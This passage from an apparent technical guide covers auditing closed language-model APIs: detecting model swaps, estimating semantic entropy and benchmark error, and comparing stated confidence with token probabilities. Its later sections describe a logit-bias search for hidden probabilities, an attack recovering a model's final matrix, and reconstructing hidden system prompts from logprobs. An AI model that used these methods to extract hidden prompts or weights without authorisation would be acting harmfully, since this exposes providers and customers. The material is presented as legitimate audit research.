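These tests can also flag differences that don't come from swapping the model. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, the rank test reported a difference 6% to 9% of the time and Model Equality Testing 8% to 14%, against the intended 5%. At one provider, Model Equality Testing rejected a Mistral model every time because the interface left out the space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. Cai and colleagues found that several providers' outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy on 100 prompts, even though both always chose the most likely token.

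The most sensitive tests are the most likely to mistake a change of hardware for a change of model. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a different hardware setup moved one word's probability by about three times the change in the 39,000-draw calculation. That word was nearly tied with another, and B3IT looks for prompts that produce such ties. Beyond a certain point, more draws only improve detection of hardware changes, such as new graphics processors. Chauvin and colleagues accept this and argue that providers should disclose any change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. That standard is reasonable for a researcher who needs reproducible results, but detecting a change isn't enough to accuse a provider of fraud.

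Before accusing a provider of serving a different model, an auditor should decide which differences are acceptable. Gao and colleagues accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit weights as faithful, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They also lowered the significance level to 1%, repeated each test ten times and required at least half the repeats to find a difference. Continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold, because an hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year. The auditor can set the threshold by running two faithful copies of the model on different hardware and recording how large the test statistic gets.

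A pass is weak evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating one as a certificate of faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. The test can also miss small changes. If an answer has a probability near 0.50, 250 draws from each model give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 12.5 percentage points, and she should publish that figure with the result. A provider that recognises audit requests could also answer them with the genuine model and serve other customers a different one.

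Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that can produce a signed record of the software and weights they run. In their benchmark, using one reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. However, this approach requires the provider's cooperation, and customers have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

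## Confidence scores and benchmark results from samples

Repeated answers can also indicate how far to trust a single reply. A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten is more likely to be right than one that gives ten different answers. The simplest score is agreement, the share of k answers that match the most common one. Agreement tends to slightly overstate how likely the model is to give that answer, because the auditor picks the most common answer after seeing the counts. If a model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, the more common one makes up 62% of ten draws on average.

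Agreement also depends on how the auditor decides that two answers match. Sam and colleagues tested agreement on school maths and got an AUROC of only 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Semantic entropy, the other sampling method they tried, did much better for GPT-3.5 but only slightly better for GPT-4o mini.

### Semantic entropy with and without probabilities

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. Two answers to a question belong in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's in Paris" belong together, but "It's in France" belongs in a different group because it doesn't imply "Paris".

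A small language model trained to recognise implication usually groups the answers by meaning, and it makes mistakes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model with a human. They agreed on 85% of answer pairs for questions whose answers had several meanings, and on 89% for questions whose answers all meant the same thing. When the model splits one meaning into two groups, the entropy comes out too high. An auditor can avoid this error if the answers have a fixed form. *HARDEN* (2026), a method for making test questions harder, groups answers by their label on three-option questions and by the final number on financial calculations.

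The original version of semantic entropy needs the probability p(d) of each sampled answer d. The probability of a group c is its share of the total:

p(c) = Σ_(d in c) p(d) / Σ_d p(d)

SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Each distinct text should enter the sums only once, because p(d) already reflects how often it appears. Long answers also need an adjustment. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 40-token answer 0.015, so the short one would count about 24 times as much. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the usual remedy, length normalisation, which replaces p(d) with the exponential of the average logprob per token and so gives both answers a value of 0.9.

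In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version for text-only access. It sets p(c) to the number of answers in the group divided by k and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

Dropping the probabilities seems to make very little difference. McCabe and colleagues compared the versions with and without them on five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The group probabilities were nearly identical on average, and neither version was clearly better at detecting wrong answers. Sequence probabilities helped mainly when a very rare answer appeared in the sample.

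*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) tested five models, including Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4.0, on six sets of questions. The three methods with the highest overall AUROC used only text, and they ranked above all four methods that used logprobs. The differences may be small, and neither study included a large commercial model. Still, this is one of the few audits that may work as well with text alone.

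Both versions fail when a model is consistently wrong, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could, in principle, reveal such cases. They are unlikely to help with one-token answers, because ten matching draws already suggest that the answer's probability is high. If it were below 0.74, the chance of drawing that answer ten times in a row would be less than 5%. With longer answers, low token probabilities may only mean that the model has many ways of wording the same mistake.

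### Why ten answers understate the spread

Entropy calculated from counts is too low on average. The reason is the same as for logarithms of frequencies. Expanding −p̂ ln p̂ around the true probability p gives a second-order term of −(p̂ − p)²/(2p), whose average is −(1 − p)/(2k). The probabilities of the m groups add up to 1, so these terms add up to

−(m − 1)/(2k)

Much of the shortfall comes from groups that never appear, which the formula for entropy treats as if they didn't exist.

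Suppose a model's answers fall into six groups with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The true entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.43 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If ten sampled answers split 6, 2, 1 and 1, two groups are missing, and the entropy calculated from the counts is 1.09 nats.

The Miller–Madow correction adds the bias back, using the number of groups observed. Here it adds 3/20 and gives 1.24. This is still too low, partly because the auditor has seen only four of the six groups.

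Coverage-based estimators try to account for the missing groups. They use a result known as Good–Turing, which says that the chance of the next answer belonging to a new group is roughly the share of answers whose group has appeared only once. In the example, two of the ten answers are alone in their groups, so the estimated coverage C is 0.8. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks every frequency by C and then computes

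−Σ_c C p̂_c ln(C p̂_c) / ( 1 − (1 − C p̂_c)^k )

The denominator is the chance that a group of that size appears in the sample at all. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare groups that did appear, to make up for similar ones that didn't. The result is 1.42, but such a close match is luck. Another ten answers from the same model might split 6, 2 and 2:

| Estimator | Counts 6, 2, 1, 1 | Counts 6, 2, 2 |
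|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| True value | 1.43 | 1.43 |

If all ten answers agree, each of these estimators gives zero, even though the true entropy may be higher. For example, a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, but its ten answers will all agree 35% of the time. If all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the Chao–Shen formula is undefined.

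McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid that estimates the total number of groups partly from how strongly the answers imply one another. They compared estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy calculated from 100 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the root-mean-square error was 1.30 with plain counts, 1.03 with Chao–Shen and 0.89 with the hybrid. For Gemma 3 12B on general questions, the error with plain counts was only 0.30. The 100-answer reference values are also a little low, because the same bias affects them less strongly.

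McCabe and Huang's estimator, SENECA, starts with a value for the share of probability in unseen groups, calculates how much should be missing if that value were right, and adjusts it until the two match. In simulations with ten draws from 20 to 50 equally likely groups, the error was 1.39 for plain counts, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. With two to ten groups, the errors were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25.

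Better entropy estimates hardly improve the detection of wrong answers. In McCabe and Huang's tests, SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators all had a higher overall AUROC than both versions of semantic entropy, but differed from one another by less than 0.001. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a bias that affects all questions similarly doesn't lower it. An auditor needs a correction mainly when reporting the entropy itself or comparing scores based on different numbers of answers.

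*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides the entropy by ln k to make different values of k comparable, but an even split between two answers then scores 0.30 with ten draws and 0.15 with 100, although the model is equally uncertain in both cases. If the number of possible answers is known, dividing by its logarithm is better, as *HARDEN* does for three-option questions.

### How many answers are enough

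Studies in this area usually sample ten answers per question, mostly because of cost. McCabe and colleagues found that the first ten answers added the most information, especially for questions with several correct answers. Further batches of ten were adding little well before the hundredth answer.

Ten answers may not be enough, though. If the probabilities of five groups are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the rarest will be absent from ten answers 40% of the time. In the six-group example, the bias with ten answers is about 0.25, and the random error is about as large. With 50 answers, the bias falls to about 0.05 and the random error to about 0.12. A correction removes only the bias, so an auditor who needs an accurate figure for one question still needs the extra answers.

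The number of samples can vary by question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* keeps sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so the auditor can draw more samples for questions where entropy is hard to estimate. Ten samples per question is a reasonable start for ranking answers by risk.

### Scoring multiple-choice benchmarks

Benchmark scoring methods also differ in whether they need probabilities or only text. Option-probability scoring compares the probabilities of the possible answers, using either the first-token letters discussed earlier or the full text of each option. Written-answer scoring extracts the model's choice from a normal reply.

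The first kind of test requires logprobs. Most interfaces that provide them still don't support the full-text version, because they return logprobs only for generated text. A results table based on option probabilities therefore has to leave out Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra or include scores obtained another way. Including such scores is risky, because the gap between first tokens and written answers described earlier for Gemma 7B is more than enough to reverse a ranking.

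Even when the model always starts with a valid letter, the two methods can give different scores. Option-probability scoring usually counts a question as correct if the right option is the most probable, while a sampled answer is correct only as often as the right option's probability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's probability of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. The model would score 75% under option-probability scoring, because the right answer is the more probable one on 75% of the questions, but about 67% on average with sampled answers.

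An auditor with logprobs can avoid this gap by averaging the probabilities of the right answers. Sampling one answer per question gives an unbiased estimate of the same average, so the auditor can include models without logprobs in the comparison, though their scores will have more random error. If some of the models reason before answering, the auditor should use written answers for all of them, since first-token probabilities would exclude the reasoning.

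Token limits on written answers affect some models more than others. When Jiang and colleagues tested ten model configurations on competition maths, the failures of the weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models were mostly wrong answers, while those of the stronger Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4-26B models were more often unfinished answers. A tighter limit could therefore narrow or reverse the gap between strong and weak models, so a benchmark report should include the limit and the share of unfinished answers.

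### What repeats per question buy

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. If x_i is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, a score based on n questions with K answers each has a variance of

( Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K ) / n

The variance of a benchmark score has two terms. The first comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others. The second comes from sampling the answers, and it is the only one that shrinks when each question is repeated. Exact token probabilities would eliminate this second term, but only if the model answers without reasoning first.

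If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 with one answer per question. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Repeats help more in comparisons between models, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions. If both answer the same questions, the auditor can compute the difference on each one, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty but not the sampling noise. If the auditor has exact probabilities and their correlation between the models is 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.) With one sampled answer per question, pairing reduces the variance by only a sixth.

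Standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 questions, under these assumptions:

| Answers per question | One model's score | Paired difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.7 points with one answer per question and 3.0 with ten. Sampling ten answers to each of the 1,000 questions, with 200 reasoning tokens per answer, would cost about $65 at the Claude Opus 5 prices used earlier.

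If more questions are available, asking them is a better use of money than repeating the same ones. With 4,000 answers, the standard error is 1.12 points if the auditor asks 1,000 questions four times each, and 0.79 if she asks 4,000 questions once each. But most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. If she only wants to know how the model performs on those questions, for example to detect a change since last month, the first term drops out. For 1,000 questions, the standard error is then 1.29 points with one answer per question and 0.41 with ten.

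A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. With ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, this would give a standard error of 0.50, half the correct figure. The auditor should first average the answers to each question, then compute the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

Related questions cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

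Lowering the temperature does not replace repeated sampling. Suppose the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. A temperature of zero removes the sampling noise, but it also rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one answer per question at a temperature of 1, so the auditor gains no precision and may shift the score.

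### Success over several attempts

Differences in difficulty between questions matter even more for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Developers use it for tasks such as programming, where tests can identify a working answer. If two models both average 50%, the one that has a 0.5 probability of solving each question on every attempt has a pass@10 of 0.999, while the one that always solves half the questions and never solves the others has a pass@10 of 0.5.

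A beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It assumes that the chance of success varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average chance that all k attempts fail is then

Π_(j=0 to k−1) (β + j)/(α + β + j)

With α = β = 1, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and pass@10 is 0.909. With α = β = 0.5, more questions are very easy or very hard, and pass@10 falls to 0.824. The sum α + β equals r, the ratio of sampling variance to real variance that determines how many draws a follow-up question needs. An auditor can therefore predict pass@k from a pilot's estimates of r and the average score, without fitting anything else.

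Jiang and colleagues used a model of this kind to predict pass@10 on 1,387 maths questions. They predicted each question's chance of success, p, from its text, then assumed that at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. With a limit of 512 tokens, this gave an average of 0.901, but the observed value was 0.514. Their beta-binomial correction predicted 0.521. Part of the improvement came from the correction's adjustment to the average chance of success. At 4,096 tokens, the correction went slightly too far, predicting 0.939 when the observed value was 0.958.

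For a single question with D correct answers in R attempts, putting the frequency D/R into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimate instead asks how often k attempts chosen at random from the R would all be wrong:

1 − C(R − D, k)/C(R, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers in ten, pass@5 is 0.78 by this formula and 0.67 from the frequency. It can't be used for k above R, so estimating pass@100 directly takes at least 100 attempts per question.

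### Grades and opinions

Some audits need the whole distribution of answers, for example when a model grades essays or fills in a survey. A model might give an essay a 3 almost every time, or it might give a 3 60% of the time and a 4 otherwise, and a single grade of 3 doesn't distinguish the two cases. The auditor can capture the difference by averaging repeated grades or by weighting each grade by its token probability.

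Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared the two approaches on 96,800 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. GPT-4o mini graded each article from 1 to 4 based on its title and abstract. To compute the weighted grade, Thelwall and Yang located the grade in the reply, took the probabilities of the valid grades from the top-5 list, rescaled them to add up to 1 and averaged the grades using these probabilities as weights. For example, if grade 4 has a probability of 0.3 and grades 3 and 2 have 0.1 each, the weighted grade is 3.4.

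The assessors had destroyed the grades of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang measured how well the model's grades correlated with the average grade of each article's department. Both approaches used five calls per article. Weighted grades had the highest correlation in 24 of 34 fields, and those 24 contained 98% of the articles, but the improvement was small. In the arts and humanities, they had the highest correlation in only three of ten fields. Asking the model to state the percentages itself worked much worse overall.

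The comparison slightly favours averaged grades, because their prompt let the model discuss the article first, while the prompt for weighted grades asked for the grade alone. Without weighting, the shorter prompt gave worse results than the longer one, so weighting by probability more than made up for the loss. Thelwall and Yang suggest that averaging perhaps 100 grades from the longer prompt might be more accurate still, but they didn't test it.

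Five repeats are too few to distinguish similar articles. Suppose the model grades two articles either 3 or 4, giving the first a 4 with probability 0.02 and the second a 4 with probability 0.10. The second article will get five 3s 59% of the time. It would take about 130 grades per article to tell the two apart reliably.

A single reading of the probabilities isn't exact either. When Thelwall and Yang sent the same article five times, the probability of a 4 was 18% in some calls and 8% in others, even when the visible reply was identical. Overall, the probabilities closely matched the frequencies of the grades, but they may not for other models. Toney-Wails and Wails report that DeepSeek's model rolled a four in all ten die rolls, although the average token probability was 0.3 for one wording of the prompt and 0.59 for the other. If these figures describe the number drawn, the chance of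 ten fours would be less than one in 1,000. An auditor who can get both counts and probabilities should check that they agree before relying on either.

In surveys, the auditor usually wants to compare the model's distribution with another one, such as the answers of a human population. Sampling makes the two look more different than they are. A common measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between the option probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. If the model and the population both choose evenly among five options, the true distance is zero, but ten sampled answers from the model give an average distance of 0.24, and 100 answers still give 0.08.

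The sum of squared differences is easier to correct. If the population's shares are known exactly, subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) for each option removes the bias. The corrected distance can be negative for a single question. The auditor should keep negative values when averaging over a survey, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back.

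## Substitutes for repeated sampling

Counting sampled answers is slow for rare words and expensive for thousands of replies. An auditor should first check whether another host returns logprobs for the same model, as Vertex AI did for Gemini in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). If none does, she can ask the model how confident it is, read a different model's probabilities, search for a token's probability by changing its score, or ask the provider for special access.

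### Stated confidence

The substitute that uses the least compute is to ask the model for its answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be right. This takes one call and a few extra output tokens. But the number is generated text and may not match any probability inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the logprobs of the answer explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. Two confidence ratings of the same answer had a correlation of 0.63, so the ratings weren't just noise, but mostly measured something other than the answer's logprobs.

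Asking a model for percentages is a bad way to recover its distribution of answers. When Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o mini for the chance that an article deserved each of four grades, more than half of the replies gave the same list: 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The list implies that 40% of the model's grades for these articles would be 3s, but over 90% were.

Stated confidence is more useful for predicting errors, though early results were weak. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tested GPT-4's stated confidence on twelve sets of questions and got an AUROC of 0.65. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values and gave 0.9 for half of its answers, so those answers couldn't be ranked against each other. For Llama 2 70B, whose token probabilities are visible, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.74 for token probabilities.

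Sam and colleagues compared QueRE with four ways of asking a model for its confidence, using two small Llama 3 models on HaluEval. They asked directly, asked for three candidate answers with a confidence for each, asked for reasoning first, or asked for a confidence at each reasoning step. These methods had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.57, against 0.75 and 0.68 for QueRE, but only QueRE had learned from labelled answers. The two AUROCs for asking directly are also identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for the probability of "yes" to a confidence question, so they probably don't come from confidences the models stated.

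Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and scored 0.103. It would have scored 0.182 if it had said "76%" every time, so its confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.247 it would have got by always stating its accuracy of 55%. An auditor therefore needs to test a model on questions with known answers before relying on its stated confidence.

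### Comparisons with logprobs

Whether logprobs do better than stated confidence depends partly on what text precedes the answer when they are read. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. Across five open models and four sets of questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, while token probabilities scored 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The change of text clearly reversed which method did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When an interface returns logprobs with a reply, they come from the prompt that produced it, so a comparison that scores the answer under a different prompt can make them look worse than they are.

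Stated confidence may compare better with token probabilities on newer commercial models than on older ones. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), models judged summaries and other texts using two methods. G-Eval asked for a rating and weighted the possible ratings by their token probabilities, while the stated-confidence method asked for a true/false judgment and a confidence from 0 to 100. On the more subjective tasks, agreement with human experts held up better under G-Eval for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but under stated confidence for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The evidence covers only four models and three tasks. The methods also used different questions and scales, so the prompts may explain some of the change.

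Hsiao also improved the calibration of the models' stated confidence by warning them that they had been overconfident and telling them to argue both sides before deciding. On fact-checking tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 to 9.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4, and from 11.2 to 4.4 for GPT-4.1. The warning produced nearly all of the improvement. The full prompt also reduced GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy by 2.4 points, while the newer models gained slightly on average. An auditor who uses the prompt should check that it doesn't change the answers being audited.

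Reasoning can make the answer's logprobs much less informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured saturation in Gemini 3 Flash's answer probabilities, meaning how far they were stuck near their maximum. Saturation rose from about 9% when the model had written 95% of its reasoning to 71% after it had committed to an answer.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested stated confidence, agreement between sampled answers, and the average of the two on three open reasoning models. If two sampled answers are both "B", with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If the answers differ, agreement is 0.5, and the combined score uses the stated confidence of one answer chosen at random.

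| Score | Answers per question | AUROC, maths | AUROC, science and engineering | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between two answers with their stated confidence did better on average than scoring eight answers by either method alone. Agreement between two answers can take only two values, so many questions tie, and stated confidence separates them. There were some exceptions, such as law questions, where eight stated confidences reached only 0.59 while agreement reached 0.67. Still, two answers with stated confidence are the best place to start for an auditor who wants to flag likely errors in a reasoning model, and they take a small fraction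 of the 500 calls that QueRE needs with ten draws per question.

Stated confidence is a poor choice when false alarms must be very rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested detectors of unsafe and made-up content at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable items. Stated confidence caught 15.5% of the bad items with reasoning and 10% without it, and token probabilities did better. Ties are one likely cause. If 30% of the acceptable items share the highest score, the auditor can flag all of them or none, so she can't set a threshold that flags only 1%.

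### Substitute models

An auditor can also put the same question to an open model and use its probabilities in place of the hidden ones. Shrivastava and colleagues scored confidence in closed models' answers using the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer. This worked even when Llama 2's answer was different, because a question hard for one model is often hard for another. But the score measures the difficulty of the question and can't show that a particular answer is wrong.

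The substitute raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 for GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2. A weighted average of GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama 2's probability reached 0.70. Giving Llama 2 a weight of just 0.1% did almost as well, because that was enough to break ties in GPT-4's stated confidence. Sampling GPT-4's answers and stated confidences five times gave 0.72, and adding Llama 2's probabilities raised that to 0.74.

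An open model's confidence is the best substitute for a closed model's when both models get the same questions right. The correlation between which questions each model got right was 0.39 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and 0.19 for GPT-4 and the weaker 13B version. These models are from 2023, but an auditor can easily test any pair of models on questions with known answers. If the closed model solves nearly everything the open model finds hard, the open model's uncertainty will be a poor guide to where the closed model fails.

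Replacing the probability itself takes closer agreement. The auditor can test for it in a pilot of, say, 100 prompts, sampling the closed model 50 times on each. She then fits a line between the two models' log-odds:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × ln( q / (1 − q) )

Here p is the closed model's probability and q is the open model's. The constants a and b correct for one model being consistently more certain or more inclined to say "yes". The auditor should use the same prompt for both models and check the predictions on prompts not used to fit a and b.

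If a substitute's predictions typically miss the true probability p by σ, ordinary counting needs p(1 − p)/σ² draws to be as accurate. The auditor estimates σ from the pilot by subtracting the pilot's sampling variance from the squared misses. For p = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the substitute is as accurate as 16 draws. She can also combine it with real draws. If ten draws give a frequency of 0.6 and the substitute predicts 0.8, the combined estimate is (10 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8)/26, or about 0.72. A substitute that misses by 0.3 is only as accurate as about two draws, so she would do better to sample.

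A substitute can't supply information that only the closed model has, however good the fit. If a provider secretly swaps the model, the substitute's probabilities stay the same. If the closed model trained on a text and the substitute didn't, the substitute's probabilities won't include the increase the auditor is looking for. PETAL has this weakness because part of its score comes from GPT-2 XL alone.

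Many detectors of AI-generated text also need the full next-token distribution. Instead of using a substitute, *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the closed model's full distribution from the part its interface reveals, and reports that detection improves significantly. One simple way to estimate the missing probabilities is to assume that they keep falling by a constant factor. Suppose the five listed tokens add up to 0.93 and the lowest has 0.04. The remaining tokens must then add up to 0.07, which requires a factor of 0.64 and puts the sixth token at about 0.025. The assumption may be wrong for any particular prompt, and the method can't be used with text-only access because it needs at least a short list of logprobs.

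### Searching with token biases

Some interfaces let a customer add a number, called a bias, to a chosen token's score before the softmax. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, describe how to use this to find a hidden logprob:

1. Set the temperature to zero, so that the highest-scoring token always wins.
2. Send the prompt without a bias, and record the winning token and its logprob.
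3. Find the smallest bias, β, that makes the token of interest win, halving the range of possible values with each call.
4. Subtract β from the winning token's logprob.

The smallest bias β that lets a token win raises its score to equal the original winner's. The token's original score was therefore β lower than the winner's, and so was its logprob. (The paper adds β to the winner's logprob instead of subtracting it, which is correct only if β is treated as negative.) If the winner has a probability of 0.6 and the other token needs a bias of 6.4, that token's logprob is −0.51 − 6.40 = −6.91, a probability of 0.001.

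A binary search that halves a range of 16 ten times leaves an interval 0.016 wide, which determines the probability to within about 1.6%. Counting would take 99,900 draws to measure a probability of 0.001 to within 10%. The search needs far fewer calls because each one rules out half of the remaining values, while almost every ordinary draw shows only that the rare token didn't appear. Reaching precision ε takes about log₂(16/ε) calls, and doubling the range to cover far rarer tokens adds only one more.

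The search can work without any logprobs if the auditor only needs to compare two tokens. Suppose "yes" is more likely than "no", and "no" overtakes it when given a bias of 2.2. Then "yes" has 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or 90%, of the probability the two share. This share is the feature QueRE uses. Ten draws would measure it with a standard error of 0.095, while one call to find the more likely token and ten to find the bias would measure it to within 0.002. If another token is more likely than both, the auditor can add the same large bias to "yes" and "no", which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

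Biases also help when the temperature is fixed at 1. A bias of β multiplies a token's odds by e^β, so the auditor can raise a rare token until it appears in about half the draws, estimate its odds from the count, and divide by e^β to recover the original odds. With the token at that frequency, k draws give the log-odds a standard error of about 2/√k, so 400 draws give the odds a standard error of about 10%, however rare the token was originally.

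Each search covers one token at one position, so long answers need many searches. Server noise limits precision by blurring the point at which one token overtakes another. Access is a larger problem, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in 2024 after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack that recovered a model's last matrix. The zero-temperature search can't run on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, because their temperature is fixed. On any other model, the auditor should make one test call with a large bias to see whether the interface accepts it and the output changes.

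### Access for vetted auditors

The remaining option is to ask the provider for more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor limited to inputs and outputs will miss rare failures that she could find using the model's internal calculations. She also can't study parts of a system, such as a safety filter, separately, or fine-tune the model to see what abilities its training has suppressed. The paper recommends giving auditors the weights or equivalent access, along with documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

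Logprobs would meet only a small part of that demand, but in membership inference, a few calls that return logprobs for the submitted text would replace thousands of samples.

Token probabilities can reveal hidden prompts, which gives providers a reason to withhold them besides copying and the theft of a model's last matrix. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from the token probabilities of the reply. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of the hidden prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. For Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33%. Returning only part of the distribution isn't a complete defence, because they estimate that about 4,600 logprobs per position would carry all the information they need from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose vocabulary has 100,277 tokens.

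A provider can reduce these risks and still give auditors access. It can give them logprobs from the model run without any customer's system prompt, limit the number of calls and bind auditors by contract. It can also run the auditor's code on its own servers and return only the test result. Casper and colleagues propose similar safeguards, including secure sites where auditors can study a model without copying it.

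Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, or experts it appoints, to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its enforcement powers over these models began to apply in August 2026. The article doesn't mention logprobs, and it gives independent researchers no right of access, so they depend on the provider's agreement.

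An auditor who negotiates access should ask for logprobs computed before temperature and truncation are applied, for text she submits as well as text the model generates. She should also confirm that the special interface serves the same model as the public one. She can apply the public temperature and truncation settings to the probabilities she receives, then compare the results with the frequencies of answers sampled from the public interface.

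The best method depends on what the audit has to measure:

| Audit | With text alone | With more access | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging likely errors | Two to ten answers with stated confidence | Logprobs from the prompt that produced the answer | One stated number when false alarms must be rare |
| Follow-up questions as features | Counts for 10 to 20 varied questions | Bias search on "yes" and "no" | Another model's replies |
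| Whether one text was in the training data | Word-by-word counts, checked against a blind classifier | Logprobs for submitted text | Substitute model alone |
| Whether one model derives from another | One draw for each of very many texts | Logprobs for submitted text | Many draws for a few texts |
| Which model an interface serves | Counts on many prompts, near-tied ones if possible | Logprob tracking | Stated identity or a substitute model |
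| Probability of a common answer | Counts, combined with a tested substitute model | Logprobs | Stated confidence |
| Probability of a rare answer | An upper bound from counts | Bias search or logprobs | Stated confidence |
| Spread of grades or opinions | Counts | Token probabilities at the answer | Stated percentages |
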